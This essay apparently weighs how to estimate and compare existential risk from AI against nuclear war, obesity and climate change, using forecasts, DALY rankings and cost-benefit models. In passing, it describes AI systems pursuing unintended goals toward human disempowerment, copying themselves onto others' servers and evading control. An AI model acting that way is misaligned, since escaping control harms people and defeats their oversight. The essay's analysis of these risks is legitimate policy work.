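Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A government that restricts what people may build owes them a justification they can examine, and a number based on intuition doesn't provide one. Insurers can justify a premium with thousands of past accidents, and physicists can use well-tested theories to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor a well-tested theory.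 A good record of predicting elections and wars doesn't help much, because those events are far more common and resemble earlier ones.

It is nearly impossible to find out who is good at estimating small risks. Suppose a hundred technologies each carried either the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction or the experts' 3%. At 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all hundred turned out safe, so even that record wouldn't conclusively rule out the experts' estimate. Humanity can observe only one transition to advanced AI, and nobody would be left to observe the result if it caused extinction.

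Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, adds that putting a number on a feeling gives it unwarranted authority. Many people who read the headlines about Hubinger's 10% figure probably took it for a measurement.

The usual reply is that declining to estimate is also a judgement. A government that does nothing about the risk of extinction from AI acts as if that risk were too small to matter, and one that halts AI development acts as if it were large, even if neither states a number. Grey and Segerie accept that no objective probability is available, but still consider experts' subjective estimates useful for setting priorities. Stating a number also lets other people see where they disagree, because "there's a serious risk" could mean 1% to one listener and 40% to another.

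I think the reply is a good argument against refusing to estimate at all, but it doesn't justify the individual numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government could choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates without settling on one. An assessor who does use numbers should therefore give a range and say where it came from. The published forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 support a range of roughly a few tenths of a percent to several percent, with some well-informed people far outside it. They don't support a single figure such as 3%, and certainly not one as precise as 0.38%.

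### Signs of a bad comparison

Published forecasts are easy to confuse because they measure different outcomes. In a 2026 study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study's threshold for catastrophe was much lower than the tournament's, although its results sound far more alarming. A catastrophe in the study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026), while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. A single very bad cyberattack could pass the study's financial threshold without killing anyone.

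Lists of famous people's "p(doom)", their probability that AI leads to disaster, have the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) records Dario Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Yoshua Bengio's as 20% for an outcome that "turns out catastrophic". Neither phrase necessarily means extinction. Christiano usually appears on these lists at 46%, which was his probability in 2023 that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His probability that most people would die in that period was 20%. He gave both numbers on the same day, so a list that used the second would show a figure less than half as large.

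Time horizons are also easy to mix up. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, notes that Hubinger's 10% is over three times the 3% that a Lancet Commission took from the tournament's AI experts. But Hubinger's estimate covers a decade and theirs covers the rest of the century, so at constant rates his yearly risk is about 27 times theirs. Shendruk, while warning about such numbers, gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, although he wrote "within the next decade". Spreading the 10% over four years instead of ten would raise the yearly risk from about 1% to 2.6%.

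Estimates also depend on who is asked. When organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a question adapted from the survey of AI researchers, the mean answer was about 50%, compared with the researchers' 16%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives self-selection as a likely reason, along with a change in the wording and the progress in AI since 2023. People who choose to attend a talk about extinction are unlikely to be typical of any wider group.

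Surveying more respondents doesn't help if they all got their answer from the same source. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the question the researchers had answered. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating the models' answers as 241 new estimates would mostly count the old surveys again.

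## Putting the threats on one scale

Comparing threats requires a common unit, even after someone has estimated the harm and probability of each. A nuclear famine would kill within two years, obesity kills and disables people over decades, and AI might harm nobody or everybody. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health made the fullest recent attempt to measure such different threats together, and published its report in *The Lancet* in October 2026.

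The commission's chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. When they started work, IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022) listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass and drug-resistant infections as threats to examine, and allowed for others to be added. The list did not include AI, but less than four years later the commission put the malicious use of AI in its top category.

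### Healthy years as the unit

A *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. A woman who dies at 50, when she could have expected to live to 85, loses 35 years. If an illness also took away a fifth of her health during her last ten years, she lost two more (10 × 0.2), for a total of 37. Using DALYs, we can compare a war with depression, which disables far more people than it kills.

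The commission did not rank threats by their total burden. It estimated how much of the burden people could avoid, as World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains:

avoidable DALYs = expected DALYs in a plausible worst future − expected DALYs in a plausible best future

Both futures run from 2025 to 2100. Suppose one disease would cause 10 billion DALYs in the worst future and 8 billion in the best, while another would cause 4 billion and 1 billion. The second disease ranks higher because its two futures differ by 3 billion DALYs, compared with 2 billion for the first, even though the first does far more harm in either future. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would score zero even if it were certain to hit, because it would do the same harm in both futures.

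This suits a health minister who wants to know where policy could make a difference. It also explains why obesity and poor schooling are on the same list as nuclear war, since Kanem said the commission deliberately used an inclusive definition of a threat. But the measure leaves out cost. Money might be better spent on a threat with 2 billion avoidable DALYs than on one with 3 billion if avoiding the 3 billion costs ten times as much.

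### The commission's ranking

The commission arranged the threats in a pyramid. Malicious AI and nuclear conflict are at the top, as the two threats it thought could cause human extinction by 2100, although it considered extinction unlikely in both cases. Fifteen "major catastrophic" threats sit below them, each associated with more than a billion DALYs. Covid-19 caused about 500 million, roughly half that threshold.

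*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the 15 threats. They include climate change, conventional war, naturally occurring pandemics, air pollution, drug-resistant infections, childhood malnutrition, smoking, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, obesity, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing. The others are low educational attainment, income inequality and the collapse of international health aid.

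| Threat | Place in the pyramid | Estimated burden, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | Second tier | 23.1 billion avoidable DALYs |
| Malicious AI | Top | About 10.4 billion DALYs |
| Nuclear conflict | Top | About 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths |
| Climate change | Second tier | 1.89 billion more DALYs with high emissions than with low |
| Conventional war | Second tier | 81 million deaths |

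The figures for AI and nuclear conflict come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026). The figures for climate change and conventional war come from *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (2026), by the science writer Julian Cribb.

The pyramid and the DALY figures rank the threats in different orders. Obesity has more than twice the burden of malicious AI but sits a tier below it, because nobody expects obesity to end the species. The top tier is based on the worst case, while the DALY figures measure expected harm. People often confuse these two senses of "comparable". 凤凰网, for example, ran its report under a headline saying that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity, but a higher expected DALY count doesn't show that. A threat can have a larger burden because it is more likely, because it would do more harm, or because policy could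 do more about it.

The choice of threats also involved judgement. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to cause extinction this century. It left out *mirror life*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells, because nobody has created it and it was too early to quantify the danger. Nobody has built an AI system that could wipe out humanity either, but forecasters had already estimated the probability of extinction from AI.

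### How much depends on one probability

Those numbers came from the 2022 forecasting tournament. According to Anderson, the commission's report says superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% and AI experts put it at 3%. Cribb gives a collective figure of 10%, but Anderson's figures match the tournament's published results.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice between them matters. If all 8 billion people alive today died, each losing 40 healthy years, the total loss would be 320 billion DALYs. A 0.4% chance of that is 1.3 billion expected DALYs, and a 3% chance is 9.6 billion.

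A catastrophe that only just met the tournament's threshold, with 800 million deaths, would cause 32 billion DALYs on the same assumption. Subtracting each group's estimate for extinction from its estimate for catastrophe gives the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction, which is 1.7% for the superforecasters and 9% for the AI experts.

| Expected DALYs from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
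|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.4% × 320 billion = 1.3 billion | 3% × 320 billion = 9.6 billion |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 1.7% × 32 billion = 0.5 billion | 9% × 32 billion = 2.9 billion |
| Total | 1.8 billion | 12.5 billion |

If the rest of the calculation stays the same, AI would rank slightly below climate change using the superforecasters' probabilities and above nuclear conflict using the experts'. It would overtake obesity only if the chance of extinction were above about 7%. Evan Hubinger put that chance at 10% for the next decade alone.

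The reported 10.4 billion lies between the two totals, but the commission's method differs from this illustration in ways that could raise or lower the answer. It measures the difference between the best and worst futures. If bad policy meant a 3% chance of extinction and good policy a 1% chance, the avoidable part would be 2% of 320 billion DALYs, or 6.4 billion. If good policy removed the risk completely, it would be 9.6 billion.

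The comparison also depends on the number of healthy years lost per death. The nuclear figures imply about 70 DALYs per death (9.35 billion divided by 133 million), far more than 40. That could be because a famine kills many small children, who lose the most years, and leaves many survivors ill. At 70 DALYs per death, extinction would cause a loss of 560 billion DALYs, and the tournament's two probabilities would give expected losses of 2.2 billion and 16.8 billion for extinction alone.

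The figure of 133 million deaths is presumably an average over futures with and without a nuclear war, not a forecast of how many people a war would kill. Even the smallest war in the famine models kills more than twice as many. The average would be about the same if the largest modelled war, which kills 5.7 billion people, had just over a 2% chance of happening and no other nuclear war were possible.

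Malicious AI and nuclear conflict therefore reach similar totals for different reasons. If the probability of extinction from nuclear war is 0.074%, as the superforecasters estimated, extinction accounts for only about 0.24 billion of the 9.35 billion expected DALYs, so nearly all of the nuclear burden comes from wars that leave survivors. For AI, extinction accounts for at least two-thirds of the total in both columns of the table. Someone who wants to save as many healthy years as possible could reasonably give the two threats equal weight, but someone concerned mainly with human survival would give AI more weight, because both groups in the tournament thought it was about five times as likely to cause extinction.

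The 11% gap between 10.4 billion and 9.35 billion is also far too small to support 凤凰网's claim that AI would do much more damage than nuclear conflict. Changing the group of forecasters changes the AI total by a factor of seven. According to Cribb, the commission called its conclusion about these two threats "tenuous".

### What "malicious AI" includes

In the passages that Cribb quotes, the commission lists engineered germs, the use of AI to bring down governments and financial systems, false AI output spreading through medicine and politics, and loss of control to AI with goals that people didn't intend. The last of these includes systems that form subgoals leading to "human disempowerment or elimination". This list is broader than the commission's name for the AI threat, which suggests that it considered only misuse. It also goes beyond the account by 凤凰网, which reports that biological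 weapons were the only route to extinction the commission described.

The label is misleading because a system like the airline's fuel planner isn't malicious, and a person who loses control of one may not be either. The tournament forecasts cover extinction from AI in general, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from terrorists and how much from misaligned systems.

Misuse and loss of control need different remedies. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for a terrorist to build a virus, but it does little about a system that has copied itself onto other people's servers. A single figure for malicious AI therefore can't help a government choose between remedies. If four-fifths of the 10.4 billion came from misuse, the government might sensibly spend most of its money on biosecurity, but if four-fifths came from loss of control, it would do better to spend it on alignment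 research and on ways to shut systems down.

### Losses that healthy years don't record

DALYs count only early death and ill health, so a permanent world dictatorship with excellent hospitals might add few of them. If AI made all important decisions instead of humans but kept everyone healthy, the total would be zero DALYs, although many people would regard it as an existential catastrophe. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues described would also score zero, or might even count as an improvement if the AI cured diseases. The commission's estimate therefore misses part of what makes AI unusual among these threats.

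DALYs also leave out people who are never born. If a girl born in 2050 dies in a war in 2080, the years she loses count, but if her parents die before having her, only the years they lose count. A smaller population can even score better, because fewer people means less illness in total. Dockrill reports that more education reduces the projected burden partly by slowing population growth.

This gives strange results for extinction. The commission's baseline forecast for all disease and injury from 2025 to 2100 is 246 billion DALYs, or about 3.2 billion a year. If everyone died at the end of 2030 and lost 40 healthy years each, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs, but nobody would be left to suffer the 227 billion forecast for the remaining 70 years. Subtracting one from the other would value the end of humanity at 93 billion DALYs, only four times the avoidable burden of obesity. Nobody should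 rank threats this way, and whether the loss of future generations matters in itself is a moral question that can't be answered with a health measure.

The 2100 cut-off also leaves out later harm. Cribb describes climate change as a possible extinction risk in later centuries, when warming could be much greater. The commission places climate change in its second tier partly because any such extinction would come after 2100.

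The age of the forecasts matters most for AI, which has changed since 2022, while the chance of an asteroid strike has hardly changed. In the 2026 survey, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Even if such a catastrophe killed only 800 million people, that increase would raise the expected burden from 0.6 billion to 3.2 billion DALYs, moving AI from below the commission's one-billion threshold to well above it.

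### Counting the same deaths more than once

The burdens of the 17 threats can't be added together, because the commission calculated each one separately and they overlap. Suppose a man's obesity gives him high blood pressure, and he dies of a stroke 20 years early. Treating either condition might have saved him, so his 20 lost years count towards both burdens, and adding the two would count 40.

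A virus designed with AI raises the same problem. If a country losing a war released it, the deaths could be counted under war, AI and disease. If this has a 1% chance of happening by 2100 and would kill a billion people with 40 healthy years left each, the expected loss is 0.4 billion DALYs. Counting that loss three times would give 1.2 billion, and this scenario alone would seem to pass the threshold for a major catastrophic threat.

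The commission's list has an entry for naturally occurring pandemics but none for engineered ones, so a virus designed with AI falls under malicious AI. A virus that a laboratory engineered without AI has no obvious place. AI therefore looks worse relative to disease than it does in Toby Ord's list, which has a separate entry for engineered pandemics.

An assessor who wants to know how much each remedy could achieve, rather than how large the total risk is, should consider the scenario under all three headings, because preventing the war, blocking the AI's help or stopping the virus would each save the same people. For the same reason, the savings should not be added together. If each remedy halved the chance of disaster, each would save 0.2 billion DALYs when used alone, and the three savings would add up to 0.6 billion. But used together, the remedies would reduce the 0.4 billion to 0.05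 billion, saving 0.35 billion.

Overlap can also be hidden inside a forecast. People who estimate the chance of nuclear war by 2100 presumably include wars that AI helps to start, for instance by making a government fear for its nuclear deterrent. If such wars account for a quarter of the nuclear burden, moving them to the AI entry would raise the AI total from 10.4 billion to about 12.7 billion and lower the nuclear total from 9.35 billion to about 7 billion. This reclassification alone would make AI look almost twice as harmful as nuclear conflict.

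The commission warned that the threats it considered can make each other worse. A harvest ruined by heat might start a war, and the war might destroy the clinics that would have detected a new disease. Someone who studies each threat as if the others were absent will underestimate all three. An assessor can guard against this by asking for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a severe pandemic given that a major war is already under way.

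### When AI lowers other risks

AI could also reduce the burden of other threats. If it led to treatments that removed a tenth of the avoidable burden of obesity, it would save 2.3 billion DALYs. That is more than the 1.3 billion DALYs we would expect to lose from AI-caused extinction if the risk is 0.4%, as the superforecasters estimated. If the risk is 3%, as the experts estimated, the expected loss is 9.6 billion DALYs, about four times the saving.

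The balance looks different if only extinction risk counts. The superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from nuclear war, engineered disease and natural disease add up to only about 0.09%. Even if AI removed all three risks, it would offset less than a quarter of the 0.38 percentage points they expected it to add. By their estimates, AI could plausibly improve health on average and still make human extinction more likely.

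The benefits of AI should count in its favour only if the alternative would lose them. A world without AI would lose the obesity treatments, but a government that restricted only the most powerful agents might keep them, because a system that designs drugs doesn't necessarily need to act by itself for months. In that case, the treatments are no reason to accept the extra risk from agents. A fair calculation compares two policies and includes all the good and bad effects of each.

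### RAND's assessment and the Doomsday Clock

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of the risks that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (RAND, 2024) covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. Separate specialists examined each hazard, and another group looked at themes that cut across them.

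RAND described what each hazard could do, how likely it was where the evidence allowed an estimate, and whether the risk was changing, rather than converting everything into one unit. It judged that the risks from natural hazards were staying about the same while human activity was increasing the others. It treated AI partly as something that could make the other hazards worse, which reduces the problem of deciding whether to count an AI-designed virus under AI or pandemics.

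This format helps an official decide which agency should prepare for what. It shows that the evidence about asteroids is strong and the evidence about AI is weak, whereas two DALY figures would look equally reliable. But the official still has to compare the hazards when dividing a budget, and without a common unit she may do so by instinct. The assessment also covers only large-scale catastrophes, so she can't use it to judge whether a billion dollars would do more good if spent on reducing smoking.

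The Doomsday Clock combines human-made threats into a single time before midnight, which stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a journal founded by researchers who had worked on the first atomic bombs, introduced the clock in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight. A panel of experts now reviews the setting every year, considering nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and technologies such as AI. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, the Bulletin moved the clock back to 17 minutes. In January 2026 it set the clock at 85 seconds, the closest ever, down from 89 seconds a year earlier.

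The clock's setting isn't based on a probability, time horizon or defined outcome, so those four seconds don't mean that the risk of catastrophe rose by 4 or 5%. Nor could anyone work out from the setting how much of the danger comes from AI. The clock also misses crises that begin and end between reviews. It stood at seven minutes to midnight before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and did not move during it. The next change came in 1963, when the clock was moved back to 12 minutes after a treaty limited nuclear tests.

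The clock gets attention and shows which way one group of experts thinks the world is heading. People who would never read a table of DALYs understand that 85 seconds to midnight is worse than 17 minutes. But the clock is no use for ranking the threats, so it can't help a citizen decide whether to worry more about AI or nuclear war.

Its most useful feature for an assessor is that the experts revisit it every year. The Lancet Commission wants to review its own estimates in a similar way, through a permanent monitor of global health threats. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview summary from a Washington think tank, describes the proposal as a rolling annual review and calls malicious AI a "wildcard". A yearly review would change little in the entry for smoking, which is based on decades of data, but for AI it could replace the probabilities from 2022 and show separately how much of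 the burden comes from misuse and from loss of control.

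## Deciding how much priority AI should get

Two equally dangerous threats can deserve very different budgets, because a budget should depend on how much harm the next dollar would prevent. That depends on what people already do about each threat and whether anyone knows what else would help.

As an invented example, suppose two threats each have a 1% chance of killing everyone. Governments spend $50 billion a year on the first, and another $1 billion would cut its risk to 0.9999%. They spend $100 million a year on the second, and another $1 billion would cut its risk to 0.99%. The extra $1 billion would do a hundred times as much good if spent on the second threat. But if researchers had no promising ideas for reducing the second threat, the money would do more good on the first.

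It is a mistake for assessors to divide money in proportion to risk, or to assume that any neglected threat is a good cause. The sign of either mistake is that an assessor cites a threat's size or current budget but never says what extra money would achieve.

### What people spend now

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the US Congress authorised roughly $900 billion for defence in the 2026 financial year. The International Energy Agency expected about $2.2 trillion of investment in clean energy, grids and efficiency in 2025, though investors would have made much of it for profit anyway.

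Nobody publishes an agreed total for spending on AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies of its kind, has had about £66 million a year, which the US spends on defence in under an hour. AI companies spend more, but how much more depends on what counts as safety spending. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring, which uses a lot of computing power, protects today's customers as well as reducing the risk from stronger systems.

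Defence budgets are an imperfect comparison, because most military spending isn't meant to prevent a global catastrophe and some of it makes one more likely. A fairer comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year. Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that the body supporting the treaty against biological weapons had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. So governments spend little on other extreme threats too.

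*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes extinction risk as a market failure, since someone who pays to reduce it gets no noticeable benefit. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale, because a country that pays for AI safety research also protects countries that pay nothing.

The institutions that deal with these threats differ more than their budgets do. Nuclear inspectors have worked under international agreements for decades, and climate negotiators meet every year. AI has national safety institutes and a 40-member UN scientific panel, created in 2025, but no international body that can inspect a developer or stop a training run. Health ministries don't fill the gap either, because existential risks remain largely outside mainstream public health, as *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* points out.

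### What a 1% risk is worth

US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure is based on what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, not on the value of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

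In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this figure to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $86,000). An effort that removes only a tenth of the risk, cutting it from 1% to 0.9%, is worth $10,000 per person. Spending 1% of GDP on it every year for a decade would cost about $8,600 per person, slightly less than it is worth.

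Jones also built a model to find the best amount to spend. In its baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves whatever part of the removable risk is left:

fall in risk = 1% × ½ × (1 − ½ᴳ)

Here G is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The model gives no weight to future generations unless Jones adds them. According to the model, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

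The first two columns of figures below come from Jones's results. The last two convert them to dollars, using GDP of $86,000 per person and a value of $10 million for each person's life.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Fall in extinction risk (percentage points) | Cost per person over ten years | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.33 | $136,000 | $33,000 |
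| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.11 | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 0.80 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.07 | $51,000 | $7,000 |
| A year of GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.07 | $62,000 | $7,000 |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

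The last two columns show that in every row, the recommended spending far exceeds the value of the lives it saves. This is probably because the March 2025 draft measures spending in ten-year blocks but the value of life in single years, which overvalues life tenfold relative to money. With matching units, even the first dollar spent in the baseline returns only about 40 cents, so the model's optimal spending would be zero.

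That conclusion is wrong for today's budgets because the baseline uses an extremely pessimistic estimate of what the first dollars can do. It implies that $1 billion, many times the British institute's yearly budget, would remove only about 1/45,000 of the removable risk. A simpler test avoids that estimate. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so $1 billion is well spent if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1 in 3.4 million.

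Whether it can do so depends partly on the size of the risk. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1.1%. At that level, the billion would need to remove one part in 37,000 of the risk. The superforecasters put the chance at 0.03%, which raises the required reduction to one part in 1,000. Both reductions seem achievable for the first few billion dollars, if they pay for things like better tests and outside inspectors. Neither estimate justifies spending hundreds of billions a year without evidence that the later billions would also reduce the risk enough.

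*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid even a risk of about 1%. But that figure assumes the spending would remove the risk completely, which no available policy would do. The paper also associates the 1% estimate with Yann LeCun, whose usual estimate is below 0.01%.

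### People who don't exist yet

All of these calculations count only people now alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also destroy everything humanity might have become.

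Bostrom estimates in *Existential Risk* that at least 10¹⁶ people might live in the future if Earth remains habitable for a long time. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Ord gives the risk similar priority but relies less on calculation. He sees humanity as a partnership across generations, in which our generation has a duty not to lose what earlier ones built and later ones would inherit.

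People can reject this for several reasons. Thorstad mentions philosophers who see no loss if future people never exist, and others who worry that our descendants might suffer. In his own best-known objection, *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he accepts that future people matter but questions the arithmetic.

Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, including this one. It can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds only ten years, because the later dangers remain. Now suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. The expected future is about 800 centuries, and removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 20 centuries, 200 times as much as in the first case. People who call extinction risk overwhelmingly important therefore need to believe that the danger is high now but will fall a long way and stay low.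 Ord believes this, but it is a forecast about thousands of years.

Another worry is that multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms could rule out almost any experiment for which someone can imagine a catastrophe. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, multiplies $5 million per life by the world's population and finds the result extremely unfavourable to colliders, even before counting future lives. With 8 billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet has an expected cost of $40 million by this method. Including Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people raises it to $50 trillion.

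One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but any threshold is arbitrary, and people could avoid it by dividing a large risk into small ones. Another is to demand better evidence as the claimed stakes rise. AI is a less extreme case than the collider, since even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is well above the risks that engineers routinely try to reduce. But a single research grant might lower that risk by one part in a billion, and a donor who assumes that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake could use that to justify almost any grant.

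Governments can avoid much of this dispute. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They say the argument from future generations goes too far because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments can't impose.

Whether to count future people matters more when the proposal is to delay AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths (an invented figure), a year's delay would lead to 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of everyone alive. Someone who counts only present people should accept the delay only if it cuts extinction risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, while someone who also counts future people might accept it for a far smaller cut.

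### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

AI already helps fraudsters, reproduces prejudice in hiring and policing, and spreads false information. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics of the focus on doomsday worry that legislators have limited time, and that companies would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than a biased product they are selling now.

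*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a related argument that AI could destroy humanity only through human failings. Since we have good reasons to correct those failings anyway, the argument goes, there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios. This last step is the weak one, because better institutions would help with many dangers but wouldn't give engineers a way to find a hidden goal in a model.

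The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. They showed different groups headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked participants how much various risks worried them.

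People worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they read. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence that worry about one danger does not simply displace worry about the other.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is weaker evidence about politics. Participants can say they are very concerned about every risk on a list, but a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. The study did not include legislators, regulators, editors or funders, and reading a few headlines is not like years of news coverage. The best reply to the objection that existential risk distracts from present harms is that some measures address both. A law that makes companies report serious incidents and admit outside auditors would help with biased products as well as with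 systems that evade control.

### Treating AI like nuclear war

The 2023 statement compares AI risk to nuclear war, and handling AI the way governments handle nuclear weapons would mean treaties, inspectors and limits on key materials. Scher and colleagues have drafted such an agreement, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

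A pause is more practical than it sounds because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Inspectors could track these chips somewhat as they track uranium. The United States and China would both have to take part. According to Scher and colleagues, a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

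The model also fits AI badly in other ways. Researchers keep finding methods that need fewer calculations, so a fixed limit on computation would allow ever more capable systems. The draft therefore also restricts some research, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips. Makrehchi adds that AI has far lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology, and that traditional treaties may be too slow for it. Once someone has published an AI model, inspectors cannot count the copies. Jones wonders whether anyone could stop a disaster if 8 billion people had the means to cause one.

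Restricting AI also sacrifices more benefits than restricting warheads, because people use AI to write software and design medicines. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, but they admit that their agreement gives up benefits from new systems, could leak secrets to rivals and creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule.

### Treating AI like climate change

The approach used for climate change relies more on shared science, national targets, taxes and lawsuits. It suits a technology that many countries and companies develop and that billions of people want to use. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research, much as a carbon tax makes polluters pay. The UN's new panel on AI resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments a common account of the evidence.

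But that panel took about eight years to complete its last full assessment, and an eight-year-old report on AI would describe a different technology. Climate scientists can also measure progress in tonnes of carbon and degrees of warming, while there is no agreed unit for the danger from AI. The biggest difference is that one careless AI developer might undo the caution of all the others, whereas no single factory can wreck the climate. Every tonne of carbon that a country avoids emitting helps a little, even if its neighbours do nothing.

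Liability has a similar limit. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company good reason to prevent harms it can pay for, but no company could pay for human extinction, and nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $8 trillion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $100 million, because they can lose no more than the value of their company.

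### The calls to slow down in 2026

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. The letter requests US support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories explained that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not say when development should slow, so ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated their request by reporting it as a demand to slow AI.

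In September, Dario Amodei went further and called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. At the end of November, Amodei set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the most advanced models (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

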